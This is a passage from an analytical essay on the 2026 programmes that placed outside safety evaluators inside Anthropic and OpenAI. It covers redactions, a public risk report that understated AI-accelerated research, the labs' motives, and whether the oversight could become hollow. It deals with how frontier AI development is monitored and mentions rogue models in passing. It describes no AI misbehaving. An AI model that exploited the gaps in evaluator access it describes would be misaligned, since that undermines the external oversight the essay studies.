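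METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private one. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2. The private version's central estimate was also just under 2, but Anthropic added there that it was plausible the company had exceeded 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Neither version was false, but the public one was more reassuring, and METR judged that it understated the acceleration overall.

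### Why Anthropic removed most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

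Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, explained the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details behind the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the company was still weighing the question.

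His safety argument is serious. If the evidence describes methods that make AI research faster, publishing it could speed up research at every lab. But the same redactions protected Anthropic's lead over its rivals in the month it planned to go public. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both call for removing the same text. One way to test the safety reason would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator, or to an official with no stake in the company. That person could, without publishing any methods, say whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

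The assessment is limited evidence about the embedded programme. McCandlish stressed that the two were separate, and the assessment's terms were looser for Anthropic than those of 15 October, which allow redactions only in narrow categories. UA.News lists these as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. If the list is complete, Anthropic might be able to remove less from the embedded team's reports. However, the company has also called details of its training and computing power commercially sensitive, and how much the public sees will depend on how it classifies them.

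The assessment shows that Anthropic would let evaluators see very sensitive material and publish unwelcome conclusions, including criticism of its Risk Report. It can't show whether the company will be equally tolerant of six people who stay in the building and examine matters it didn't choose.

### What outweighed the cost

Embedded evaluators learn a lab's secrets, so low competitive risk can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to admit them. The risk does help explain the terms. Anthropic withheld its model architecture, and OpenAI withheld access to Slack and unsupervised conversations. These were among the things that would have harmed the labs most to share.

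The most direct explanation for the labs' change of mind is their own safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already said that outside assessments guard against blind spots and help to build trust, but the company did not then offer outside evaluators a place to work inside it. The attack on Hugging Face exposed a large blind spot, and Anthropic's incidents exposed smaller ones, so both companies had reason to value a second opinion more.

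Reputation became more important at the same time. OpenAI needed to repair its standing, and Anthropic was about to raise money from investors. Investors may be more comfortable with a company that lets outsiders examine it, though a finding like METR's in November could also alarm them.

The labs may also have weighed the cost of evaluators against that of a forced slowdown. Reuters observed that AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators cost a lab 12 units and a forced slowdown would cost it 60. If admitting evaluators cuts the chance of a slowdown from 40 to 15 percent, it saves the lab 15 units on average, more than the evaluators cost. If it cuts the chance only from 10 to 5 percent, it saves 3 units, less than they cost. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed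 up its own development?* noted that President Trump opposed a slowdown, so the lower percentages seem closer to the truth for 2026. Fear of a compulsory slowdown was therefore probably a minor reason at most for admitting evaluators.

Regulation in a weaker sense mattered more, at least to OpenAI, which cited the White House Accord as a reason for its agreements. But the Accord can't be the original cause, because both companies had made their pledges seventeen days earlier. California sued OpenAI on the day the company signed the agreements, so the suit itself came too late to have prompted them.

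Shared funders and personal ties seem to have affected which evaluators the labs chose more than whether they used evaluators at all. METR had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for years and received the deepest access at Anthropic. Apollo, which Coefficient Giving has funded, received the best-documented access at OpenAI. But Accenture has no such ties and Anthropic named it first, so a commercial relationship can also lead a lab to trust an evaluator.

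None of this explains why Anthropic gave evaluators more access than OpenAI did. If the severity of an incident determined how much access a lab gave, OpenAI would have given more. Anthropic may have given more because it had closer ties to METR, or because it wanted to lead on a practice its chief executive had proposed. OpenAI also had more to fear legally, because a plaintiff could use an evaluator's findings against it. Comparing only two labs is not enough to choose among these explanations.

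### Whether the programmes could become hollow

By late November neither programme had run long enough to show that it had changed a decision. METR's earlier reviews at Anthropic did have some effect. After examining the section of the February Risk Report on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines of its updated review. Such a revision is easier to obtain than a change in what the company builds or releases. The November assessment could produce stronger evidence, because crossing the acceleration threshold would oblige Anthropic to do specific security work. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

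The terms now make it easier for outsiders to see whether the practice is failing. METR can object publicly to Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding. Evaluators could do neither under the summer pilot. They still can't report what they never come across, which is why critics consider unsupervised conversation so important, and why Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

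Having too few evaluators causes the same problem even where access is good. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. METR's experience after the Hugging Face attack supports him. Beth Barnes has said that METR struggles to recruit enough researchers, so adding staff will be hard. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was much more positive. He thought that a rogue model is a real business risk and that oversight therefore serves the company's long-term interest. If he is right, a lab has its own reason to keep the evaluators effective.

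The labs have the most control on the third test, which is who can change the practice. They choose the evaluators, set the terms and can let the agreements lapse. Anthropic compares its programme to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away when a contract ends. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a lab has some reason to avoid offending it if access runs out in eight weeks or four months and the lab decides on the next agreement.

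Critics of OpenAI say that these controls make its programme less than an independent assessment. Mother Jones objected that the company can set different terms for each assessor and that it describes the work as collaboration. The complaint is strongest in the case of Goodfire, which mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, because a company can benefit from such help without the public learning much. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but did not.

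Mowshowitz was more positive about the programme as a whole, since nobody had forced OpenAI to choose credible partners and worthwhile questions, but he insisted that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. OpenAI had weakened the idea before the assessors arrived, rather than weakening a practice that already worked, and it could still give them more access in a second phase.

Later agreements will be a better test than the promises of 2026. If Anthropic removes as much from the embedded team's first report as it did in November, its narrow categories will have made little difference. If either lab declines to renew an agreement soon after a damaging report, other evaluators will notice, whatever reason the lab gives.
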